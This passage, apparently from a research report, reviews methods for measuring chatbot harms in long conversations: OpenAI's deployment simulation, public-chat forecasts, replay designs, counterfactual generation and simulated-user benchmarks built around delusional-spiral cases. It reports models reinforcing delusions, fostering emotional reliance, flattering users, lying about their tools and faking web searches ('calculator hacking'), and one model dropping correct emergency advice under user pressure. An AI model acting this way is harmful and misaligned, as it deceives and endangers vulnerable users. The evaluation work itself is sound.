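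### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has made the comparison on a large scale with unselected turns. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once it is in use. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each history up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they tested the forecast by having the same grader examine the new model's replies to real users.

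The data included about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The data excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The researchers revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results, and made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

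OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a small typical error, a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The study also shows that selecting conversations for their bad outcomes makes predictions less accurate. OpenAI's usual tests include "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Where a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance, while Deployment Simulation predicted it in 12 of 13.

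The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, next to the rate for its predecessor GPT-5.2.

| | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Lies about its tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
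| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The forecast was almost exactly right about a threefold rise in lying about tools. But on the three kinds of misbehaviour closest to the incidents, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been slightly more accurate. Across all 20 kinds, the method showed no overall advantage over that assumption, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed a lot.

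The forecast error for delusional beliefs may be due to chance. If the forecast used the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, a rate of 3.1 per 100,000 corresponds to about six replies. The forecast for emotional reliance would rest on about 21 replies, while the observed rate implies 64, and chance can't explain a difference that large. Among the 11 kinds of disallowed content, the forecast was too low for eight and too high for two. This imbalance could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a replay may underestimate how often a model misbehaves, even without selection.

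To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the histories were the same as in real use, so any difference from the recorded rate had to come from the environment, meaning the software, settings and tools around the model. To isolate the effect of the histories, they also kept the environment constant and compared GPT-5.4's replies on its own histories with its replies on GPT-5.2's.

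The environment caused most of the worst errors. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers suspect that the replay ran on different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

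A 21-fold error is less likely for a flattering reply than for a behaviour that depends on a browser, because plain conversation is easier to recreate. But encouraging emotional reliance requires no tools, and the forecast for it was still three times too low. The change of prefixes accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, so the environment must also have contributed to that error. If OpenAI can get the environment wrong with full access to its own systems, an outsider working through the API easily can too.

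Tools make a faithful replay harder, because a web search repeated today returns different pages. In a separate test with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, the code files as they were at the time and examples of past responses. Another model, asked to tell real runs from imitated ones, mistook the imitation for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An investigator could use the same approach for a chat that included web searches.

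The study also suggests that test recognition is unlikely to explain why a model behaves better in a replay that uses an intact transcript. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99% or more of conventional evaluations. Test recognition is harder to rule out for DelusionEval because anonymisation sometimes put full names with professional titles into casual chats.

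For a typical category, the recorded rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI edited the system prompt. A control for the Brooks case should therefore use conversations from the same weeks.

### Why a good average says little about one conversation

A Deployment Simulation forecast is an average of p(h) over the histories found in ordinary use, so errors at individual histories can cancel out, and rare histories hardly affect the result. Suppose one reply in 100,000 belongs to a spiral like Brooks's, and the live model reinforces the delusion in 90% of those replies but the replayed model in only 45%. The replay would show half the true rate in the conversations that matter here. But the overall rate would be too low by only 0.45 per 100,000, which is less than a quarter of the error in the forecast for delusional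 beliefs, so checking the average after release would not reveal the problem.

The same applies to the finding by Williams and colleagues that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary tests over the method's single reply per history. They give no figures, but the result is plausible for ordinary use, where the recorded histories already reflect how people talk to a similar model. It doesn't show that extra turns are unimportant when a user and chatbot encourage each other for weeks, because such conversations barely affect the average.

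Sample size is another limit. OpenAI says the method, as tested, can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The company could check its GPT-5.4 forecasts against about 700,000 new conversations, but the record of an incident contains only one reply at each point in the conversation.

### Public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a public alternative called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had newer models rewrite the last reply in each. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted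 which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time.

That is useful for rough comparisons between products, but individual forecasts can be far off. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a companion analysis that included additional models, in which 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were worst for behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks.

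WildChat is a poor control for harmful incidents in long chatbot conversations. About 67% of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they offer little evidence about what happens after 500 messages. The original replies also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An outsider can have GPT-4o continue these conversations, but WildChat has no original GPT-4o replies to compare the results with. A public collection of long chats labeled with model versions and dates would provide a better control.

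### The same model in the app and through the API

Most replays use the API, whereas Brooks and Raine used ChatGPT itself. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through ChatGPT's web interface and half through the API. A language model played the user, starting from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic ideas and similar themes. Each conversation had 20 turns, each made up of a user message and a reply. For the web conversations, assistants copied the messages across by hand.

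Two people graded each reply, rating the strength of every instance of harmful or protective behaviour from 1 to 3 and adding up the ratings. GPT-4o averaged 12.70 points of harmful behaviour per reply through the API (standard error 1.48) and 7.40 in the web interface (standard error 1.33), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also referred the user to outside help about 40 times as much in the web interface. GPT-5 averaged fewer points of harmful behaviour through the API (1.95) than in the web interface (2.26), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

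These figures compare whole conversations rather than replies to the same history. The simulated user responded to whatever the chatbot wrote, so a small early difference could make two conversations diverge. But GPT-4o's behavior in the two settings grew more alike, and after about 15 pairs it reinforced delusions to a similar degree in both. Replaying the same histories in both settings would show how much of the gap comes from the interface alone.

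This result makes the milder replay in DelusionEval harder to explain. If the web interface made GPT-4o milder, a replay through the API should look worse than the record, so a missing system prompt is not an obvious explanation. But Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in October 2025 with a newer version of GPT-4o, after OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Some of the milder "GPT-4o" replies on the web may therefore have come from another model. ChatGPT may have behaved quite differently when Brooks used it in May.

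Even in the API, the model behind a name can change. The study used a GPT-5 endpoint (the address through which a program reaches a model) that OpenAI describes as pointing to whichever version ChatGPT is using at the time. In mid-August 2025, harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour on this endpoint by about ten to one. By early October, protective behaviour was ahead by a similar margin. Results from the corresponding GPT-4o endpoint stayed about the same.

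An investigator who replays a conversation from May 2025 needs that month's model version and system prompt, which only OpenAI can supply. If the company no longer has them, the investigator can run several dated versions and report how much the results differ. If all of them reassure Brooks at the 19 May turn in most tries, the missing version matters less. If the share of reassuring replies ranges from 10% to 90% across versions, the replay can't show what ChatGPT was likely to tell him that day.

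## What the record cannot show after the first different reply

If OpenAI supplied the exact model and system prompt that Brooks used in May 2025, an investigator could sample ChatGPT's replies to him as often as needed. But once a new reply differs in substance from the original, the rest of the conversation depends on what Brooks would have written back, which nobody can sample.

### The model's part and the user's part

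Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the user's messages, and a₁, a₂ and so on the chatbot's replies. The probability of a whole trajectory is

P(trajectory) = P(u₁) × P(a₁ | u₁) × P(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one message, from the user or the model in turn, given everything before it. Multiplying the factors requires no assumption about people or chatbots. An investigator who has the model can estimate the factors for its replies, a₁, a₂ and so on, by sampling from it after any history, including an invented one. For each of the user's factors, those for u₁, u₂ and so on, the transcript contains only one sample, the message he actually sent.

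Brooks carried on after ChatGPT told him on 19 May that he wasn't manic, but one outcome is little evidence of how likely he was to do so. The transcript can't show whether he would have carried on nine times in ten or one time in three. His choices also depended on events outside the chat, such as his brother's remark.

Grouping similar moments helps a little. Brooks's transcript contains dozens of his reactions to reassurance but, if his lawyers are right, none to a sceptical answer from ChatGPT. Adam Raine's chats may be more informative because some replies did suggest that he seek help, and an investigator can read what he wrote next.

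Even if answers to reality checks are classed only as reassuring or sceptical, 50 checks allow 2^50 possible sequences of answers, about a million billion, and the transcript records just one of them.

Fixed-history replay can estimate each of the model's factors along the recorded path. Their product is the chance that the model would have kept to that path if the user had sent the same messages. The made-up figure of 36% for 50 reassurances in a row (0.98^50) was one such product. This product isn't the chance of the harm, since other paths may reach the same endpoint. Researchers can also use the formula to reweight logged conversations, which matters for calculating a rate over whole conversations.

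### When a difference in the reply matters

A newly sampled reply almost never repeats the recorded one word for word, but the difference usually matters little. A user would probably respond the same way to "You don't sound crazy" and "No, this isn't crazy." A material divergence is a difference large enough to change what the user would plausibly say next. In the formula, it shifts the probabilities of the user's next message, which a change of wording alone leaves roughly the same.

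Whether a difference between replies matters depends on the user. If a reply praises a theory but adds that a mathematician should check it, one user will ignore the advice and another will write to a professor. Investigators can ask raters whether the recorded next message still fits after the new reply, but raters will catch only the obvious mismatches, because a message like "Go on" fits after almost any reply, including one that would have made this user stop.

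Small differences in wording also add up. If each reworded reply has a 1% chance of changing the conversation's course, the chance that at least one of 200 will change it is 87%.

A replay can diverge materially from the record early on. In the DelusionEval windows that Moore and colleagues chose for endorsing delusions, GPT-4o's endorsement rate was 48.7 percentage points lower than the original chatbots'. So, by the judge's labels, at least 48.7% of the new replies lacked an endorsement that the recorded reply contained. If half of all replies diverge in this way, independently of each other, the chance of five replies in a row without a divergence is about 3%.

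### One exchange in three designs

In an invented example, a user who has worked on a theory with a chatbot for a week asks whether he is deluded. The recorded reply assures him that he isn't and that the theory is sound. In his next recorded message, he thanks the chatbot for confirming it and asks for help with a letter to a university. To the same question, the model under test replies that the theory is wrong and points out the error.

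In fixed-history replay, the investigator scores the new reply as careful, then continues from the original record, which still contains the chatbot's reassurance and the user's thanks. This keeps the history coherent, but the test can't show how one honest answer would have affected the rest of the conversation.

In frozen-user replay, the investigator sends the recorded user messages one by one and keeps the model's new replies in the history. If the model rejects a theory that the original chatbot confirmed, the user may still appear to thank it for confirming the theory. The model might correct the misunderstanding, or read the thanks as sarcasm or a sign of illness. It might also give way and help with the user's letter. In each case, the investigator learns how the model treats someone who doesn't take in anything it writes. Some people with a firm delusion do disregard correction,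 but the design assumes that every user does so at every turn.

In the third design, a simulated user reads the rejection and writes a new message. The simulated user might ask for details of the error, defend the theory, accept the answer or leave. The conversation stays coherent, but the reaction comes from the user model, not the transcript.

| | Does the new reply stay in the history? | Next user message | User's reaction to the new reply |
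|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history replay | No | Recorded | Not needed |
| Frozen-user replay | Yes | Recorded | Assumed to be none |
| Simulated user | Yes | Newly written | Supplied by the user model |

A frozen-user replay can also test only endpoints in the chatbot's replies, because the user's messages are recorded. If the endpoint were the moment when Brooks writes that he believes the theory, every run would reach it, even with a model that called the theory nonsense from the first day.

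Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulation face the same problem. They can replay the traffic that a car's sensors recorded, but the recorded vehicles keep to their old paths. If the new software brakes where the old software kept going, the car behind may run into it, and the simulator registers a crash that a real driver would have avoided by slowing down. Engineers therefore also use simulated drivers that react, which they can check against a huge number of recordings of people braking behind other cars. No comparable collection shows how people in the third week of a delusion react when they read that their theory is wrong.

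### Similar averages, different verdicts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the three designs directly in *TurnFlow*. Their benchmark tests whether a model keeps track of a user's requirements, and none of its scenarios is about delusion or suicide. In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees describes a partnership with a coffee shop. Over several messages, the plan grows to include daily deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes. The owner then asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model must point out that the business can't handle all this work. The verdict depends on the final reply. Conversations average 9.1 exchanges, each made up of a user message and a reply.

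On the same 200 cases, models passed 32.5% with a fixed history, 35.0% with frozen user messages and 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted. The largest gap is eight cases, so judging by these averages, the choice of design hardly matters.

A further experiment with selected conversations gave different results. Chen and colleagues picked scenarios on which two models had received opposite verdicts when each talked to the reacting user. They then gave one model (the target) material from the other model's conversation (the source). In one version, the target received only the source's user messages and wrote all the replies itself. In the other, it received the source's whole history and wrote only the final reply. As a control, models received material from their own earlier conversations.

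| Material reused | Failing target now passed | Passing target now failed | Verdict flipped in same-model control |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole history | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

The user messages were enough to change about half the verdicts, even without the source model's replies. The simulated user had written them in response to those replies, so they carried some of the source model's influence. Brooks's messages carry ChatGPT's influence in the same way. For example, any message in which he uses ChatGPT's term "chronoarithmics" reflects an earlier reply. An investigator who sends his messages to Claude is therefore testing Claude with a user whom ChatGPT has partly shaped.

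The percentages would fit samples of 48 pairs in each direction, in which case each percentage is uncertain by about 14 points either way. A bigger doubt is that Chen and colleagues chose the pairs because their verdicts differed, so some targets had probably failed or passed by luck and might have received the other verdict in any new conversation. The controls don't measure this, since they reuse the model's old conversation. A fresh conversation between the target and the reacting user would have been a better baseline. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of the source model's material from the effect of simply having a different conversation. Under either explanation, the verdict depended heavily on the course of the conversation as well as on the model.

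The averages can agree despite all this because changes in opposite directions cancel, as errors can in a Deployment Simulation forecast. With a reacting user, 73 of the 200 cases passed, and in the replay with frozen messages, 70 did. Three cases changing from pass to fail could produce that difference, but so could 40 changing from pass to fail and 37 from fail to pass. The replay would then give the wrong verdict on 77 conversations, although its average would be off by only 1.5 points.

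The controls are somewhat encouraging for replays that use the model originally involved in an incident. When a model received the user messages from its own earlier conversation, its verdict flipped in only 3.6% of cases, presumably because its replies were similar enough that the old messages still fitted. If the original version of ChatGPT again reassured Brooks at nearly every check, his recorded messages would remain plausible for a long stretch of the replay.

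But that result comes from short conversations in which the simulated user followed a prepared list of aims whatever the model replied. Chen and colleagues had also removed scenarios on which their judge gave inconsistent verdicts, which keeps the control figures low. If every nine exchanges carried a separate 3.6% chance of a different outcome, more than half of all conversations with 200 exchanges would be affected. In DelusionEval, GPT-4o often departed from a record that was mostly its own. An investigator should therefore run a frozen-user replay many times before relying on it, note where each run first diverges materially, and disregard everything after that point.

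### Do the chatbot's replies change what the user writes?

Frozen-user replay would be sound if the chatbot's replies had no effect on the user. Some researchers take a version of this possibility seriously. People have long had delusions involving radio and television, which shaped what they believed without necessarily making them ill. A user's delusion might likewise have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied.

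The Stanford chat logs are weak evidence against this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations in which either side expressed romantic interest lasted more than twice as long as others. The changes in the chatbot's replies concern the user's influence on the chatbot. The longer conversations could reflect the chatbot's influence on the user, but a user who was already attached would both talk longer and draw more declarations of love from the chatbot.

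Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of the messages in the same 19 people's chats to separate the two directions. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. Users did so in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6%. The team then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message adds to an influence that fades over the following turns. For a user's message it has the form

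log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

Here z₁ and z₂ are the accumulated influences of the chatbot's and the user's earlier delusional messages, and β₁ and β₂ measure the strength of each. A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages.

To test whether the chatbot's messages mattered to the user, the team removed z₁ and refitted the model. The fit became much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, when about 8 would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The chatbot's messages therefore helped predict what the user wrote next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages could predict.

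Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction doesn't prove cause. When a conversation turns to a delusional topic, both sides will write delusional messages for a while even if neither persuades the other. The labelling may add to the effect, because the language model was given the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled, and a chatbot's endorsement could have affected how it labelled the user's answer. Neither explanation relies on chance, so both remain possible even though the statistic of 2,988 is too large to be chance.

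In the fitted model, the chatbot's strongest influence was on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages added 1.09 to the log-odds that its next message would be delusional, roughly tripling the odds. Its influence on the user averaged 0.38, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. The effect of a single chatbot message on later replies halved within about two and a half replies, but new delusional messages usually arrived before the effect of the old ones had faded, so the influence built up.

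If this is right, each replay design removes a different effect of the model's new replies. Fixed-history replay keeps putting the original endorsements back into the prefix, so one honest reply cannot make the next more likely. Frozen-user replay lets the model's new replies affect its later ones but not the user. TurnFlow provides experimental evidence that a model's earlier replies matter. Chen and colleagues took 320 cases in which a model had consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final request into a single message. The models then consistently passed half of the cases. Part of the improvement may come from having the facts in one place, but the new version also removed every earlier reply that had gone along with the plan.

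Mehta and colleagues modelled only endorsements of delusions and left out refusals and corrections. Their results therefore give reason to expect that Brooks's messages would have changed after an honest reply, but do not show how. Mehta and colleagues also note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so the change may not have been for the better.

A formal model shows how far two conversations can separate when each side responds to the other. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who is unsure whether a claim is true and begins at 50%. Each round has four steps:

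1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence.
3. With probability π it reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, trusting the report.

Each report multiplies the odds of one answer by 1.5. If the user happens to state the false opinion first and the chatbot flatters her, her belief in it rises to 60%. She then has a 60% chance of stating it again and receiving more support for it. Once the reports for the false answer outnumber those against it by twelve, she is more than 99% certain of it, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

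The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With π at 0.8, all users started with the same belief and the same chatbot, but some soon became confident of the truth and others of the falsehood. With π at 1, half of the conversations ended in a spiral. The team also tested a chatbot that invented evidence just as often but ignored the user's opinion. It caused significantly fewer spirals at every level of π above zero, so the feedback between user and chatbot caused more spirals than the false evidence did alone.

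This simulation models an idealised reasoner considering one yes-or-no question, and it proves nothing about Brooks. It does show why keeping the user's statements fixed can mislead. If we replace the chatbot in a simulated conversation that ended in a spiral with an honest one (π = 0) but keep the user's recorded statements, she still states the false belief to the end. If she can react, spirals with the honest chatbot are very rare.

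### Keeping the original luck

Even with a perfect user model, running the conversation again would answer only the rerun question, because chance would affect both sides' choices anew. The narrower avoidability question concerns the original occasion, with one reply changed and everything that was due to chance left as it was.

Oberst and Sontag studied the medical version of this question, whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment, in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). In their method, the analyst infers from the actual outcome what the unobserved chance factors were probably like, changes the treatment, and runs the model of the patient forward with the inferred factors instead of new ones.

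Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to a chatbot's output. At each step, their software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token comes up exactly as often as in ordinary sampling. Because the random numbers are separate from the model's calculation, one can change an earlier word and reuse them. In their illustration, a chatbot says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and keeps the original random numbers, the reply then mentions the colour of lavender. With new random numbers, the rest of the reply takes a completely different form.

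A simplified example shows how this differs from resampling. Suppose a model could give only two replies, reassuring or sceptical. At one point in the record it had a 60% chance of reassuring the user, and it did. If an earlier reply had been honest, the chance would have been 30%, so resampling would produce reassurance in 30% of tries. Reusing the original random draw raises the figure to 50%, because that draw is already known to have favoured reassurance.

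The 50% depends on the rule that turns random numbers into replies. Other rules match both the 60% and the 30% but give any answer from 0 to 50%. Oberst and Sontag stress that no amount of data can decide between such rules, because they differ only about events that never happened together. A chatbot company can overcome this difficulty by choosing the rule, writing it into its software and storing the state of the random number generator with every reply. Chatzi and colleagues found that storing the state takes very little memory.

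A saved chat normally contains only the words, not the random numbers used to choose them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) presents a way to infer those numbers from the text. Many sets of numbers could have produced the same text, so the method yields a range of possible alternatives. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such calculations always make the recorded token more likely than it would otherwise be. This makes little sense once the new conversation differs materially from the recorded one. If the tenth word of a flattering reply was "brilliant", the calculation makes "brilliant" more likely as the tenth word of the new reply, even if that reply is about seeing a doctor.

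None of this covers the user. Oberst and Sontag's method requires a model of the patient, and they demonstrated it on a simulated patient with sepsis. In a chat, the user takes the patient's place, and no software contains the rule that determined Brooks's next message from the chatbot's reply and his mood that day. An investigator would have to assume how likely Brooks was to respond in various ways to replies he never received, and then assume how those responses relate to what he actually did.

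The transcript and the surrounding evidence narrow the choice of user model. Brooks let ChatGPT talk him out of his brother's doubts. According to Chandra and colleagues, he also came to suspect the chatbot of flattering him and carried on regardless. Yet he gave up the belief after one sceptical assessment from Gemini. A user model that can't reproduce all three reactions is a poor model of Brooks, but many models could reproduce them and still predict different responses to an honest reply in the first week.

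## How simulated users are built and what tests with them have found

A simulated user is a program that implements a user model. In most published tests, the program is a second language model instructed to play a person. Its design limits what a test can find, regardless of how realistically it behaves. For instance, if the simulated user never gives up a belief, the test can't show that an honest reply would have changed anything.

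### Inside a simulated user

The persona describes who the simulated user is. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) based its personas on published accounts of real cases, noting each person's earlier vulnerability and the role the chatbot had taken on, such as a romantic partner or an oracle. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intentions, such as having a belief confirmed or playing down symptoms.

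The simulated user also has instructions that the chatbot never receives. Weilnhammer and colleagues told theirs to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a reply that would count as a safety failure. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used a similar hidden goal and added "anchors", actions the user must take at set points, such as disputing the last reply or revealing a deadline. The simulator words each message itself, after writing a private plan that takes the chatbot's last reply into account.

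Anchors make repeated conversations more alike. When the ImpactBench team ran the same scenarios several times, pairs of runs disagreed on 6.1% of the planned objectives with anchors and 18.9% without. But anchors also make the simulated user more persistent. The team's experts judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 71% of the conversations they reviewed, so the failure rates don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

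Some simulated users tend to give in or resist in a particular way. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical triage chatbots in which simulated patients played down their symptoms. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then withdrew that advice after the user played down the symptom without adding any medical information. A fixed-history replay of the first message would have recorded only the correct advice.

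A stopping rule sets when a simulated conversation ends. In SIM-UT's tests, conversations ended after ten exchanges (each a user message and the reply), or earlier if the chatbot referred the case to a clinician or the user had no more questions. Weilnhammer and colleagues also allowed ten exchanges, but let the simulated user stop once it judged that the chatbot had failed. That rule could hide recoveries, because a conversation might end just before the chatbot would have corrected itself. To check, the team continued the shortened conversations to ten exchanges, and the results hardly changed.

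Finally, a judge scores the transcript, and the information it is given affects the score. ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the conversation and the definition of the behaviour but not the persona or the hidden goal. A judge told that a user is heading for a breakdown may rate a reply as dangerous when it would otherwise seem harmless.

Even doctors differ in how they rate single replies. When 27 doctors rated exchanges for Weilnhammer and colleagues, their scores correlated at 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with the automated judge's. At that level of agreement, one score is weak evidence about a reply, but averages over hundreds of replies can still be informative.

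### Scripts, improvisation and explicit states

Simulated users differ most in how the chatbot's replies affect them. In a scripted test the replies have no effect, because researchers write all the user's messages beforehand. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used a script of 30 messages, one for each day of a month, in which a stressed and sleepless man moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. The researchers sent them in the same order to 15 models in late 2025. This is a frozen-user replay with an invented user. It treats every model alike, but the man gets worse on schedule even if a model gives him excellent advice. Only the chatbot could change the course of events, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so by ending the conversation on day 30 instead of answering.

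An improvising user has a persona but no script. In *Spiral-Bench*, Paech had the language model Kimi K2 play a highly suggestible "seeker", and Kirgis and colleagues used the same model for the user in their comparison of ChatGPT's app and API. The conversation stays coherent because Kimi K2 responds to each of the chatbot's replies. But nobody has specified how much a sceptical reply weakens the seeker's belief. That depends on Kimi K2's training and on chance, and the researcher can only infer it from the conversations.

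A third kind of simulator keeps an explicit record of the user's state and updates it after each reply. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, the idealised reasoner's state is a single belief. *SimAI* (2026) represents a person as a network of thoughts, emotions, bodily sensations, behaviours and outside events, with links showing which of these trigger or reinforce others. Different parts of the network become active at different points in the conversation, and the language model writes the user's message from the active part.

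An explicit state lets anyone inspect and change the simulation's assumptions. Suppose a user's conviction starts at 50 out of 100, each reassurance adds 5 points, each sceptical reply takes off 10, and the user drops the theory once the figure falls below 20. The user would then drop it after four sceptical replies in a row, or after 16 if each took off only 2 points. Nobody has measured how much a sceptical reply lowered Allan Brooks's conviction, so an investigator who simulates him this way should run the test with several values. If the conclusion changes with the value, the simulation hasn't settled the question. An improvising persona makes a similar assumption, but it is much harder to find and vary.

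### Which models start a spiral

A simulated conversation, unlike a fixed-history replay, can start with a harmless question and show whether the model being tested would create the problem itself.

The first tests of this kind, in 2025, found large differences between models. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes 30 conversations of 20 turns each per model. It reports safety scores above 86 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528.

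*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) presents a test with 16 scenarios of 12 user messages each. The user states the delusion openly in half of the scenarios and only hints at it in the rest. All eight models tested encouraged delusions at least some of the time. According to *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"*, an article from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, Claude Sonnet 4 was the least harmful and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most.

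The article's author repeated one of the hinted scenarios in April 2026 with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 soon stopped playing along, urged him not to act on his plan and gave him a crisis line number. Gemini 3, in its fast mode, went along with the plan to the end and gave him advice on filming it. He had only one conversation with each model, but the result shows that a model released after the original test could still fail a published scenario.

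*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is based on 18 reported cases of harm. One, which closely matches Adam Raine's, involves a 16-year-old whose conversations with ChatGPT moved from schoolwork to despair. The team had GPT-5 turn the cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and write about 19 user messages in advance for each scenario. In every scenario, the user's condition worsens in stages taken from clinical research.

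A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. Across four models, it rated 53% of replies as making harm less likely and 37% as making it more likely. On average, 86.7% of GPT-5's replies helped, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play. GPT-5 did worst at the first stage of distress, where 76.4% of its replies helped, compared with 93.0% at the fourth, presumably because a crisis is easier to recognise once the user describes it plainly.

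The user's messages were fixed, so no reply could change the course of events, and the figures for "improves" and "worsens" reflect only GPT-5-mini's judgment of each reply. GPT-5-mini received a description of the scenario, including the expected harm, but not the earlier conversation. OpenAI's models both wrote the messages and judged the answers, which may have given GPT-5 an advantage. This is unlikely to explain its 61-point lead over Euryale, but it might matter in a comparison between two good models.

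Weilnhammer and colleagues let the simulated user react to the chatbot's replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 user profiles three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge rated each conversation from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the nine chatbots, had the best average score at 1.02. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

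In the main test, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 won, one Claude model played the user and another judged the result. When the team repeated Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations with GPT-5 in both roles, the Claude model's score rose from near perfect to 1.9 (lower is better). That was still better than any other chatbot's score in the main test, but the choice of simulator and judge evidently accounted for part of the original result.

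The ranking of chatbots also depended on the persona. With a user who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, the two Grok models behaved much like the rest, but with a manic user they were far more harmful than the others. Brooks's lawyers say he had shown no earlier sign of mental illness, so it isn't obvious which of the 30 profiles, if any, would fit his case.

The most recent results come from ImpactBench, which tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 48,540 conversations of at most six exchanges each. On mental and emotional health, the models showed the desired behaviour in 79% of tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only about 53%. A persistent user can therefore still draw harmful behaviour from current models within six exchanges. But we can't infer from these figures whether a 2026 model would lead someone like Brooks into a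 delusion, because they cover much more than delusions, including excessive flattery and clinical diagnosis, and the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures.

The tests differ so much in design that a score from one can't be set against a score from another.

| | User's messages | Length | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paech | Improvised | 20 turns | 30 conversations per model |
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | Scripted | 12 user messages | 16 scenarios, 8 models |
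| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) | Scripted | About 19 user messages | 2,160 scenarios, 4 models |
| *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* | Scripted | 30 user messages | 1 script, 15 models |
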